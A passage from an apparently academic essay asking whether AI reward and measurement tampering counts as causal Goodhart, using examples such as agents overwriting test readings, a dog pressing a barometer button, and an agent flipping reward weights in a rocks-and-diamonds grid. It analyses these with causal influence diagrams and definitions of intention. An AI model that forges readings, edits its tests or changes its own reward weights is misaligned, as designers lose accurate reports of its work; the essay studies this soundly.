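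Selective tampering is less clearly an intervention in the usual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an "appropriately exogenous causal process", roughly one that comes from outside the system. Eberhardt and Scheines likewise require that nothing in the system causes the intervention. The agent's decision to overwrite a particular reading breaks this rule, because the failure to meet the goal causes that decision. The agent's general policy of overwriting failures may still satisfy the rule if the agent had the policy before it began the tasks. Adopting the policy would then be a parametric intervention, which changes how M depends on G, even though no single decision to overwrite is an intervention of either kind.

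### Which tampering does do(M = m) describe?

Of the four equations, only the one for overwriting matches do(M = m), and it matches fully only when the agent overwrites every reading. An agent that overwrites half of them at random produces a mixture of forged readings, each a case of do(M = good), and unaltered ones. A good reading therefore means a 63 per cent chance of success, which is between the 50 per cent for a forged reading and the 90 per cent for an unaltered good one. Bad readings are as reliable as before, because the agent forges only good ones.

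This agent tampers selectively, forging a reading only when it has failed, so a designer who catches a forgery can be certain that the goal was not met. Even for a single forged reading, do(M = good) gives the wrong answer, because it would leave the designer's probability that the goal was met at the initial 50 per cent. A forged reading carries no information about the goal only if the agent chose which readings to forge without regard to the goal.

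The general claim that do(M = m) cuts the link between the measure and the goal becomes true by definition if an act counts as do(M = m) only when it leaves the two independent. No case of tampering could then count against it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It considers a rule that seems natural, on which an act sets a variable if it gives the variable the intended distribution and leaves everything else in the model as it was. Under this rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every experimental test, even if its arrows point the wrong way. Deciding whether an agent has set M therefore requires looking at what it did, such as which line of code it replaced, and not only at the resulting readings. The readings alone may not distinguish tampering from a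 poor sensor anyway. A sensor that passes 95 per cent of successes and 55 per cent of failures would give the same figures as an agent that overwrites half the readings of a good sensor.

Adding a bias and changing the observation function are interventions on other variables, do(W = w) and do(Θ = θ), and the goal usually still affects the measure. Both still satisfy the premises of the argument for calling tampering causal Goodhart, which require only that the agent raises M by a route that does not pass through G. Selective tampering also satisfies them, because overwriting a reading raises the measure without improving the goal, even though the goal influences whether the agent overwrites it. The argument therefore does not need the claim that tampering cuts the link, and it is stronger without that claim, which is false for most ways an agent can tamper.

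## Who acts, and who is mistaken?

In Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart, the same person wants to be taller, takes up basketball, and is disappointed when they don't grow. When an AI tampers with a measurement, the designer has the goal but the agent changes the measure, and only the designer has a reason to be disappointed. The argument's premises cover both cases because they don't specify whose goal it is. The published definitions of the four types do specify this, and tampering by an AI falls under two headings.

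### The regulator and the agent

Manheim and Garrabrant call the party whose goal is at stake the regulator. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action makes the measure stop tracking the goal, whereas in adversarial Goodhart an agent with different goals does this. A teacher who alters grades to impress a school inspector is an example of adversarial Goodhart, because the teacher has spoiled the inspector's measure.

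Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two kinds. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal of its own and anticipates how the regulator will use the measure. The measure is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is unrelated to it, and the agent arranges for X to be high in the cases where its own goal is met. For example, a designer might pick the program with the highest score, where the score gives some credit for neat formatting. An agent that wanted a certain feature in use could put it only in the neatly formatted programs, and the designer would then tend to pick programs that have it. This agent has not tampered with anything, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that an agent could get the same result by altering the causal structure.

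The other kind is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India that they treat as possibly untrue. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Here the regulator gives the agent a reason to care about the measure:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M

The agent then raises M through a cause that the regulator overlooked, which in the story is breeding:

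wild cobras killed → dead cobras handed in ← cobras bred

Manheim and Garrabrant classify this case as both adversarial Goodhart and causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. It is also their closest match to reward tampering. A reinforcement-learning agent may start with no goals, and then its new goal is simply M. The agent that flips the weight on rocks is like this. It goes on delivering diamonds and isn't opposed to the designer. The adversary in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, however, is naturally opposed to the person in charge because both depend on the same resources.

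The two labels are compatible, because "adversarial" describes who acted and "causal" describes what happened on the graph. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversarial agents can produce any of the other kinds of failure. So tampering that researchers classify as adversarial Goodhart could also be causal Goodhart. The adversarial label adds that someone other than the designer acted, for their own reasons, which the causal label leaves out.

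Their general definition of a Goodhart effect refers to a goal that "the optimizer intends", but a tampering agent doesn't intend G. The definition fits only if the designer counts as the optimiser and the agent as the means. That is a reasonable reading of the cobra effect, in which the regulator optimises through other people's actions.

Researchers who study how people respond to scoring rules have a model that includes both parties. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. An applicant who contributes more to get the job is improving if contributing builds skill, but gaming the rule if contributions only reflect skill that programmers already have. Miller and colleagues treat the applicant's response as an intervention on a causal graph,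 much as the reduction would. But they also need an agent model, which specifies what the applicant gives up to make each change and assumes that the applicant chooses the change with the greatest net benefit.

The causal graph alone cannot replace a model of the agent. In one of their examples, practice leads to skill and skill leads to a score, and the company sees only the score. An applicant can practise, inflate the score directly, or do both. If the effort each takes doesn't depend on the other, the applicant only inflates the score, and skill stays the same. If doing both together takes little enough effort, the applicant also practises, and skill goes up. The graph is the same in both cases. The applicant is not mistaken in either case, unlike the would-be basketball player.

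### The dog and the barometer

AI systems can also make the basketball player's mistake. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, set up a toy problem to test whether standard learning algorithms would make it.

A dog in a Scottish house wants to go for a walk in the sun. In each period the air pressure is high or low with equal probability, and the dog can't see which. High pressure brings sun in the next period nine times in ten, and low pressure brings rain nine times in ten. The dog can see a barometer, which is right 90 per cent of the time. The barometer has a button that makes it read high in the next period whatever the pressure is. The graph is

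sun on the walk ← pressure → barometer reading ← button

The dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. It earns 8 points for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one. It loses 8 points for wearing the wrong thing in either weather and 1 for waiting or pressing the button. Sunshine is therefore the goal, and the reading is a measure of it. Ashton classifies the problem as metric manipulation.

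The best policy is to wait for a high reading and then leave without a coat. Sun follows 82 per cent of honest high readings, so the walk is worth 5.12 points on average (0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8). The dog waits one period on average, which takes off 1 point and leaves 4.12. After pressing the button, it knows nothing about the pressure, so sun and rain are equally likely and a walk without a coat is worth 0 on average. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low averages 2.06, because it starts with an honest high reading only half the time and otherwise loses 1 point by pressing. It would do better, averaging 3.48, if it never pressed the button and put on a coat whenever the reading was low.

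Ashton trained two algorithms on this problem, ten times each. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates what each action is worth in each situation from a stored memory of past experience. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns only from the policy it is currently following. DQN learns less efficiently, so Ashton trained it for 100,000 episodes and A2C for 20,000. Ashton then scored the resulting policies over 10,000 episodes.

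DQN pressed the button in all ten runs, with a mean reward of 2.05. A2C learnt to wait in all ten, with a mean reward of 4.15. In a second experiment, the pressure had a 75 per cent chance of staying the same from one period to the next, so the current weather was a useful clue. DQN again learnt to press the button in every run and averaged 0.87, while A2C found the best policy every time and averaged 3.58. The button misled DQN only when the pressure was hidden. When Ashton made the pressure visible to it in the first experiment, DQN waited in all ten runs and averaged 5.39.

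Ashton hypothesises that DQN gives genuine and forced high readings the same estimated value because its memory records that the barometer read high but not whether the dog had just pressed the button. If a quarter of the high readings in memory came from the button, leaving without a coat after a high reading would seem to be worth 3.84 points (0.75 × 5.12). Pressing the button guarantees a high reading, so it would seem to be worth nearly 3 points after deducting the penalty for pressing. In fact, pressing it and then leaving without a coat loses 1 point on average. Ashton adds that DQN learns about policies other than the one it is following, so good results from genuine readings can also raise its estimate of the value of pressing.

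A2C's success surprised Ashton, because A2C had no more information than DQN about whether a reading was genuine. Ashton tentatively suggests that the value of a high reading depends on what the dog did earlier, and A2C learns only from episodes in which its current policy chose those earlier actions. The experiment used default settings and networks with no memory of earlier actions. Ashton acknowledges that letting the dog see its past actions might solve the problem, so the result is better evidence that this mistake can happen than that it is common.

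### The same button with a different reward

Suppose the dog has an owner who wants it to walk only in the sun. The owner can't follow it outside and so scores it by the barometer. The dog gets 8 points for leaving when the reading is high and loses 8 for leaving when it is low. The dog still loses 1 point for waiting or pressing. The probabilities are the same as in Ashton's first experiment.

| Policy | Average points if the weather counts | Average points if the reading counts | Walks that are sunny |
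|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a high reading | 4.12 | 7.0 | 82% |
| Press the button if the reading is low | 2.06 | 7.5 | 66% |

The owner's dog should press the button. It gets a high reading after one press at most, whereas waiting might take several periods. It has the same causal graph as Ashton's dog and makes the same intervention, do(reading = high). Both dogs raise the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal, so both cases count as causal Goodhart. But only Ashton's dog is wrong about how to earn its reward, because its reward comes from the weather, while the owner's dog gets its reward from the reading.

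Better causal knowledge therefore has opposite effects on the two dogs. Ashton's dog would stop pressing the button if it learnt that the button has no effect on the weather. The owner's dog could know this and still press, because the button changes the reading. Until it discovers that, it will wait for untampered readings and mostly walk in the sun.

Some theory suggests that capable agents will have the relevant knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learnt an accurate model of what its actions lead to. The more steps it can handle, the more accurate the model must be. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 201 steps. If an action has a 50 per cent chance of some result, its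 model's estimate of that chance must be within about 5 percentage points of the truth. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which Ashton's dog could not, and an agent may still be ignorant of rare events. But an agent this competent would seldom confuse a forced reading with a genuine one if it could see the difference. If its environment included the program that scores it, its model would also cover the effects of editing that program.

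Manheim is less sure that greater capability will prevent causal mistakes. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that working out what causes what takes a lot of computation and data, and that building AI won't change this. One example is a policy of killing birds because they eat crops, which overlooks that the birds also eat pests. Manheim expects AI systems to make mistakes like this once people deploy them widely, because the earlier test environments are too simple to reveal such mistakes.

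Both could be true of the same agent. A set of software tests is much easier to understand than a farm, so an agent might know exactly how to overwrite its tests and still be mistaken about the birds. Garrabrant's remark that AI systems can easily avoid causal Goodhart errors is plausible for agents in the position of Ashton's dog. It isn't reassuring about agents in the position of the owner's dog, because they aren't making an error. Someone who knew only that tampering is causal Goodhart might expect it to become rarer as agents improve, but the reasoning above suggests that reward tampering would become more common.

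### Is the designer the one who is mistaken?

Defenders of the reduction can reply that there is still a mistake, but it is the owner's. The owner took a high reading to mean high pressure and left out the arrow from the dog's action to the reading. Justin Shovelain holds this view, and Mateusz wrote up his ideas in the typology that traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstood causal graph. They argue that somebody who knew all the relevant facts could in principle work out the best thing to do, so only ignorance or a lack of computing power can cause trouble.

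Their account of adversarial Goodhart explains how a careful owner could make this mistake. They describe it as a case where the environment changes between somebody learning the causal graph and acting on it. If the owner tested the barometer before the dog noticed the button, the readings would have tracked the pressure as expected. The owner's graph was good enough for the tests and became wrong when the dog started pressing the button.

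Other work gives this reply some support. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, analyses failures between a "victim" and an "opponent", and traces them to models that don't fully account for what other agents do. Two of the five failure modes resemble tampering. In one, the opponent feeds the victim false evidence. In the other, the opponent controls a system that the victim relies on and can, for instance, change the victim's stored scoring rules. In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim says that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, tampering happens because the designer has an inadequate model of the agent.

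It is understandable that designers get the causal graph wrong. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design scoring rules that lead people to improve instead of gaming must, in effect, be able to work out the graph. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi report in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a system that learns without taking causal structure into account can end up with a measure misaligned with the goal. Ignorance of the graph can therefore cause Goodhart problems, but Shovelain makes the stronger claim that misunderstanding causes all of them.

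We can test the stronger claim with a designer who knows about the arrow but cannot remove it. The earlier agent meets the goal on half its tasks and overwrites every reading to "good". A designer who doesn't know about the tampering will still be 90 per cent confident of success after each good reading, while one who does know will correctly put the chance at 50 per cent. But the designer who knows still can't tell which tasks succeeded, because every reading is the same.

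A knowing designer may be able to limit the damage by relying on the measure less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far this helps. One of their applications is a search engine that ranks websites by their text and metadata. The goal, G, is how relevant a site really is. The measure, M, is how relevant it looks, and site owners can inflate it. Some are better at this than others, and all of them put in more effort when the ranking depends more on M. If the search engine gives M a weight of β, then

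M = G + β × gaming ability

ranking = β × M

Suppose that relevance and gaming ability are unrelated, and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average squared difference between a site's ranking and its true relevance is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving M too little weight, and the second is the error from the manipulation that the weight encourages. With no manipulation, the search engine could set β to 1 and have no error.

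| What the designer does about manipulation | Weight on M (β) | Average squared error | Correlation between G and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Keeps re-estimating the weight until it fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Commits to the best possible weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

The designer who ignores manipulation does no better than one who gives every site the same ranking, while the best-informed designer removes 71 per cent of that error. The best-informed designer knows every arrow in the graph, every equation and how gaming ability varies across sites, and would choose the same weight again, so the remaining 29 per cent is not due to a mistake about the graph.

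Shovelain could answer that the designer is still ignorant of something, because they can't see how good each site owner is at gaming. This causes the remaining error. If all the owners were equally good at gaming, the designer could subtract the same amount from every reading and recover G exactly. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) show in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* that an algorithm can make manipulation-proof predictions if the designer knows what manipulation costs and the costs take certain forms. So knowing about the arrow is sometimes enough. But not knowing one site owner's ability is different from misunderstanding how the variables are related, just as someone can understand a fair coin completely without knowing how it will land.

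The arrow may also leave a designer worse off even when nobody tampers. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* models two parties who share the risk of one party's uncertain income, which that party can misreport at a cost. Typically, the best contract that prevents misreporting sets the same payment for all incomes in a lower range, and above that range the payment changes by less than income does. Both parties understand their situation and the reports are honest, but they share less of the risk than they could if misreporting were impossible.

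Whether the knowing designer's case counts as Goodhart depends on the definition. Mateusz says a Goodhart failure occurs when the target doesn't change as expected and finding this out shows us that we should have intervened differently. Neither condition holds for the designer who commits to the best weight. By this definition, tampering that a designer foresees and accepts is not a Goodhart failure, so the reduction would be false for those cases. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition has no such conditions, because the statistical relationship between goal and measure can collapse whatever the designer knows.

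Manheim and Garrabrant are not entirely consistent about whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake. They say that it requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding, but later attribute it to mistakes about causes or a lack of foresight, and Manheim's essay calls it "always a mistake of understanding". Reducing measurement tampering to causal Goodhart requires their first statement. Without it, an agent's edit to its own tests would count as causal Goodhart only if the designer had failed to foresee it, although the edit and its effect on the test results would be the same either way.

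## Can a causal graph show that an agent tampers on purpose?

A causal graph shows what an intervention changes but not why it happened. Suppose that a cleaning robot earns points whenever a camera on a shelf sees no dirt. One day the robot's mop handle catches the camera and swings it round to face a clean wall. Another day the robot turns the camera to the wall to earn more points. The graph is the same on both days:

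dirt on the floor → camera image ← camera angle

Each time, the robot has performed do(angle = facing the wall), and the image looks clean whether or not the floor is. Yet most people would say the robot tampered with the camera only if it meant to.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults learn about causes, distinguishes the ideal interventions of causal theory from the intentional actions of real agents. An intentional action often works as an ideal intervention, but when a robot turns the camera because doing so raises its score, the reason for its action is part of the system.

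*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes causal graphs from influence diagrams in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms. A causal graph can express the physical stance, which explains events by their physical causes, while an influence diagram can express the intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by what it is trying to achieve.

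### Adding the agent's decision

A causal influence diagram has square nodes for an agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for what it maximises and round nodes for everything else. A dotted arrow into a decision shows something that the agent knows when it decides. The agent chooses how its decisions depend on this information, and the analysis assumes that it chooses whatever gives the highest expected reward. For the cleaning robot, two paths lead from its decision to its points:

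decision → dirt on the floor → camera image → points

decision → camera angle → camera image → points

Researchers still use these diagrams. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

Everitt and colleagues use causal graphs to look for instrumental goals. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Turning the camera meets both conditions. But the definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent, so the robot has this instrumental goal even if it knocks the camera by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect such goals to matter mainly for agents capable enough to exploit them, and leave open whether exploiting them requires causal reasoning.

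### Three plans for the rocks and diamonds

In the game with rocks and diamonds, the agent receives a reward at every time step for whatever is in the goal area. In the full version of the game, the weights start with the wrong signs, −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user stands next to the agent's starting position, and if the agent visits the user's tile, the weights change to the intended +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can still reverse either weight by stepping on that weight's tile. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, which allows three main plans.

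| Plan | Diamond weight | Rock weight | What the agent delivers | Reward per step | Reward per step under the intended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user and do the task | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walk round the user | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both weights to +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond and 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

The agent can set both weights to +1 by walking round the user and stepping on the diamond weight's tile, or by visiting the user and then stepping on the rock weight's tile. Either way, once everything is in the goal area, it gets three times as much reward per step as it would for doing the task.

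The diagram has a path to the reward through the objects and another through the weights:

action → objects in the goal area → reward

action → weights → reward

The user cares about the objects and so wants the agent to earn its reward through them. The path through the weights indicates that tampering may be an instrumental goal.

### What a diagram can rule out

An arrow only means that one variable can depend on another, so "may" is the right word. Everitt and colleagues mention one exception, a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. The agent could still change such a function but would gain nothing by it.

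Tampering can also take too long to be worthwhile. Suppose that changing a weight and fetching the rocks takes 20 steps longer than delivering the diamond alone, and that the agent earns nothing in the meantime. An honest agent with L steps left after delivering the diamond earns L points in those steps, while a tampering agent earns 3 × (L − 20). The tampering agent earns more only if L is greater than 30. In a shorter game, the path through the weights still exists, but using it would lower the agent's reward.

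A missing path is stronger evidence. If no path runs from the agent's decision through a variable to its reward, the agent cannot raise its reward by influencing that variable, whatever the numbers are. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this for diagrams with a single decision, and also proves that if there is a path, some choice of numbers gives the agent a reason to use it. So a diagram alone can rule out a goal but cannot show that the agent has one.

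Their example is an algorithm that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may have an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. The researchers suggest rewarding the algorithm instead for predicted clicks, based on a separate model of each user's original opinions. The new diagram has no path from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward.

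Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found a weakness in this reasoning. Developers would usually train the click model on past data, which would reflect how earlier posts had changed people's opinions. If people reacted differently to posts, the click model would make different predictions, and the algorithm would learn to recommend different posts. The algorithm would be adapting to its own influence on people even though the diagram has no path for that influence. *Agent Incentives* does warn that the model must predict the original user's clicks, but only in its text, not in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a missing path is reliable only if nothing else in the system affects how non-decision variables depend on their causes.

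### Incentives to control a variable

With the numbers filled in, a diagram can support a positive finding. *Agent Incentives* defines an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether the agent's influence on one particular variable matters to its reward. To test for one, give the variable X the value that some other decision, d, would have given it, and leave everything else as the agent's best policy would make it. The agent has an incentive to control X if this changes its expected reward under every optimal policy:

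E(reward with X as under d) ≠ E(reward)

We can apply this to the game by treating the choice of a whole plan as one decision. The best plan earns 3 per step. If the rock weight instead had the value it would have had after a visit to the user, the same deliveries would earn 1 − 2 = −1. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the rock weight.

But it also has an incentive to deliver the diamond, since without the diamond it would earn 2 instead of 3. The test flags both legitimate and illegitimate means. Even an agent that is only trying to do the task has to change the weights, because it earns nothing for diamonds until it has visited the user. Visiting the user and stepping on a weight's tile both affect the reward through the same path, from action to weights to reward.

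*The Veto Variable* (2026) identifies the same problem in a model where a person can override an agent. The agent might earn the person's trust by behaving well, or it might manipulate what they see. Both strategies work through the person's observations, so the path test cannot distinguish them. *The Veto Variable* recommends checking for a direct arrow from the agent's decision to the observations, which would mean the agent can change what the person sees without changing how it behaves. This check works for the cleaning robot, which can change the camera image without cleaning the floor. It works less well for the rocks and diamonds, because visiting the user also changes the weights without moving any diamonds.

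### The reason for an action

An agent may have an incentive to bring about an outcome but act for some other reason. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by comparing the agent's action with alternatives. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

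More exactly, an agent intends to affect a set of variables if fixing them at the values its action gives them would make some alternative action at least as good for the agent, and fixing only some of them would not. The definition needs sets because an agent can have several reasons for acting, none of which would be enough alone.

Suppose that the agent sets both weights to +1 and delivers everything, and that the alternative is to do the task.

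| Fixed at the values the tampering plan gives | Reward per step for doing the task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Rock weight (+1) | 1 |
| Rocks delivered (2) | −1 |
| Rock weight and rocks delivered | 3 |

Doing the task becomes as good as tampering only if the rock weight and the number of rocks delivered are both fixed, so the agent intends to affect both. By this comparison, it doesn't intend to affect the number of diamonds, which is the same under both plans.

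The result changes if the alternative is to stand still. The rock weight then stays at +1, so we don't need to fix it, but the diamond weight stays at −1 and nothing reaches the goal area. To match the 3 points from tampering, we must fix the diamond weight, the diamond delivered and the rocks delivered. So the agent now intends to affect the diamond weight but not the rock weight, although neither its behaviour nor its reward has changed.

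Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to the modeler. They suggest the default action, which is often to do nothing, and perhaps also the action society regards as moral. For tampering, the natural alternative is doing the task, but the modeler must know what the task is to choose it.

Their results also depend on which variables the model contains. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends it to hit him but doesn't intend him to die. If his death is the only variable, that person intends his death. The game with rocks and diamonds has the same problem. If we combine the rock weight and the number of rocks into a single variable, "points from rocks", the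 agent intends to get more points from rocks, and the analysis no longer shows that it intends to change a weight.

### Would the agent still do it?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. Under the paper's version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another policy would be at least as good for the agent if that policy were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. When several outcomes together give the agent its reason for choosing a policy, the guarantee must cover all of them but nothing unnecessary. The calculation for the tampering agent is the same as before. It intends the rock weight to be +1 and two rocks to be in the goal area, because if both were guaranteed, it could do the task and still earn 3.

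The new definition corrects a fault in the older one, under which an agent could intend something it had no power over. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that earns reward while somebody watches videos, and earns the most if they fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome only if that outcome is the best of those it considers possible. This implies that the algorithm intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, even though it cannot influence whether they fall asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if it believes its decision causes that outcome.

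This definition also distinguishes side effects from intended effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so he didn't intend to destroy it. He did intend to get the insurance money, because he wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway.

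The same question distinguishes the robot's two days. Suppose somebody else were certain to turn the camera to the wall. A robot that had knocked the camera by accident while mopping would still mop the same way, but one that had turned it for the points would no longer need to turn it. A robot that knew its mopping would knock the camera, and mopped anyway, is a harder case. The law may treat an almost certain side effect as indirectly intended, but Ward and colleagues define only direct intent.

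The definition relies on what the agent believes, which is hard to inspect in an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this gives the same answer as the original definition if the agent behaves optimally under every such intervention and switches policy only for strictly more reward. In the game, we could lock both weights at +1 and see whether the agent still goes out of its way to reach the tiles.

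They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

Another case was less convincing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have shown GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A test for tampering could fail in the same way, because telling a coding model that its tests will pass whatever it writes might also give it evidence that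 somebody is checking for tampering.

Intention in AI still has no agreed definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition an open problem, and notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems describes the attempt as "the road to hell". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. It argues that an agent can come close to meeting this definition without planning. If training rewards a result, and makes an action more likely because it leads to that result, the agent plausibly wants the result. The paper is less sure that such an agent has beliefs, because the agent has no model of the world.

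### Does the purpose belong to the agent or to its training?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

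In the game, suppose we disconnect the weight tiles so that stepping on them does nothing. An agent that we retrain in the new game will stop visiting the tiles, but one whose policy we froze after the original training will keep going to them. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

The graph can show this with an added node for each variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. An arrow from the added node for the weights to the added node for the policy means that the policy adapts to changes in how the tiles work. Another experiment, in which the reward no longer depends on the weights, shows whether the agent values the weights for their own sake. If the agent then stops adapting to changes in the tiles, it valued the weights only as a means to reward.

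The behavioural test of intention gives a similar result for frozen policies. Ward and colleagues apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers later placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin could not fully explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed its route. Similarly, an agent might learn to step on a weight's tile out of habit and continue after the weight was locked at +1. The test would find no intention to change the weight, even though training had strengthened the habit because stepping on the tile changed the weight.

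For such an agent, "on purpose" describes the training better than the trained policy, though this doesn't mean the developers wanted the tampering. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses Ward and colleagues' definition, assesses intent from the design, and counts an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The designers built the game's agent to maximise reward, not to change weights, so by this standard the tampering is probably unintended. Unlike frozen game-playing policies, language models adapt to what they read, and Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for their test to apply approximately.

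Purpose can also be a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume that it pursues a given goal, with any level of competence. If an agent sets both weights to +1 and fetches the rocks, we would predict its behaviour better by assuming that it pursues the reward it observes than by assuming that it pursues only diamonds.

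### Who decides that it is tampering?

These tests can provide good evidence that an agent changed a weight for the sake of reward. Whether the change was tampering depends on something else. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function in terms of conditions that the user, explicitly or implicitly, assumes will hold. While they hold, the user expects the reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail. (The intended range for a sensor plays the same part.)

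In the game, the agent counts as tampering if it walks round the user or steps on the weights' tiles. Walking round the user counts even though it leaves both weights unchanged. Stepping on both tiles counts even though it reverses both weights, which gives them their intended values. An agent that did this and then delivered only the diamond would earn 1 per step, as the user wanted. Roger and colleagues' definition would exclude this case, because the agent has achieved the result instead of creating an illusion of it.

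The usual mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, how actions change them and what reward each state gives. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is not enough to identify tampering, because the weights are part of the state and nothing marks them as part of a reward function. A game designer could build the same grid as a puzzle in which players are meant to discover that stepping on a tile makes rocks valuable. The states, actions, rewards and best plan would be the same, but a player who stepped on the tile would be solving the puzzle, not tampering.

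An agent can also change a weight on purpose without knowing that this breaks a condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example that Ward and colleagues also use. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, an agent may know that a tile brings more reward without knowing that the tile controls how somebody judges the agent's work. The agent intends to change what the tile controls but doesn't intend to interfere with its evaluator.

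Defenders of the reduction can reply that Goodhart's law also depends on somebody's intentions. A graph with arrows between diamonds, rocks and points doesn't show that anybody wants diamonds. If the user wanted rocks, the initial weights would be right, and an agent that delivered two rocks would be doing its job. Manheim and Garrabrant's four types all depend on a goal that comes from outside the graph. This reply is correct, so dependence on a designer's wishes is not in itself a reason to put tampering in a separate category.

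But tampering depends on more of the designer's wishes than causal Goodhart does. Suppose two designers want diamonds and no rocks. One regards the weights as part of the evaluator and expects the agent to leave them alone. The other deliberately lets the agent choose the weights, wrongly expecting it to choose sensible ones. In both cases, the agent sets both weights to +1 and delivers everything. Both cases are causal Goodhart, with the same goal, graph and intervention. But only the first agent has tampered, while the second has gamed a badly designed reward.

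One could try to remove this difference by including the conditions in the goal, so that G becomes "diamonds delivered without touching the weights". Stepping on a tile would then lower G directly as well as raising M:

G ← stepping on the tile → M

This is still causal Goodhart, because the agent raises M by a route that does not pass through G. But according to the reduction, tampering leaves the goal untouched, and here it would not. The enlarged goal might also include rules unrelated to measurement, such as not damaging the walls. An agent that knocked down a wall to reach a rock would then break the enlarged goal, and so would one that stepped on a tile. To tell which of them had tampered, we would still have to ask the designer which parts of the grid belong to the evaluator.

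## What changes when the measure is the agent's own evaluator?

The graph G → M leaves out the effect of a reward on the agent that earns it. Holding a lighter to a thermometer has no effect on the person holding the lighter, but developers use reward to train the agent's later behaviour, and the reward may be the agent's only evidence of what the designer wants. The graph also leaves out that the evaluator may run on a computer the agent can control.

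### What does a reward stand for?

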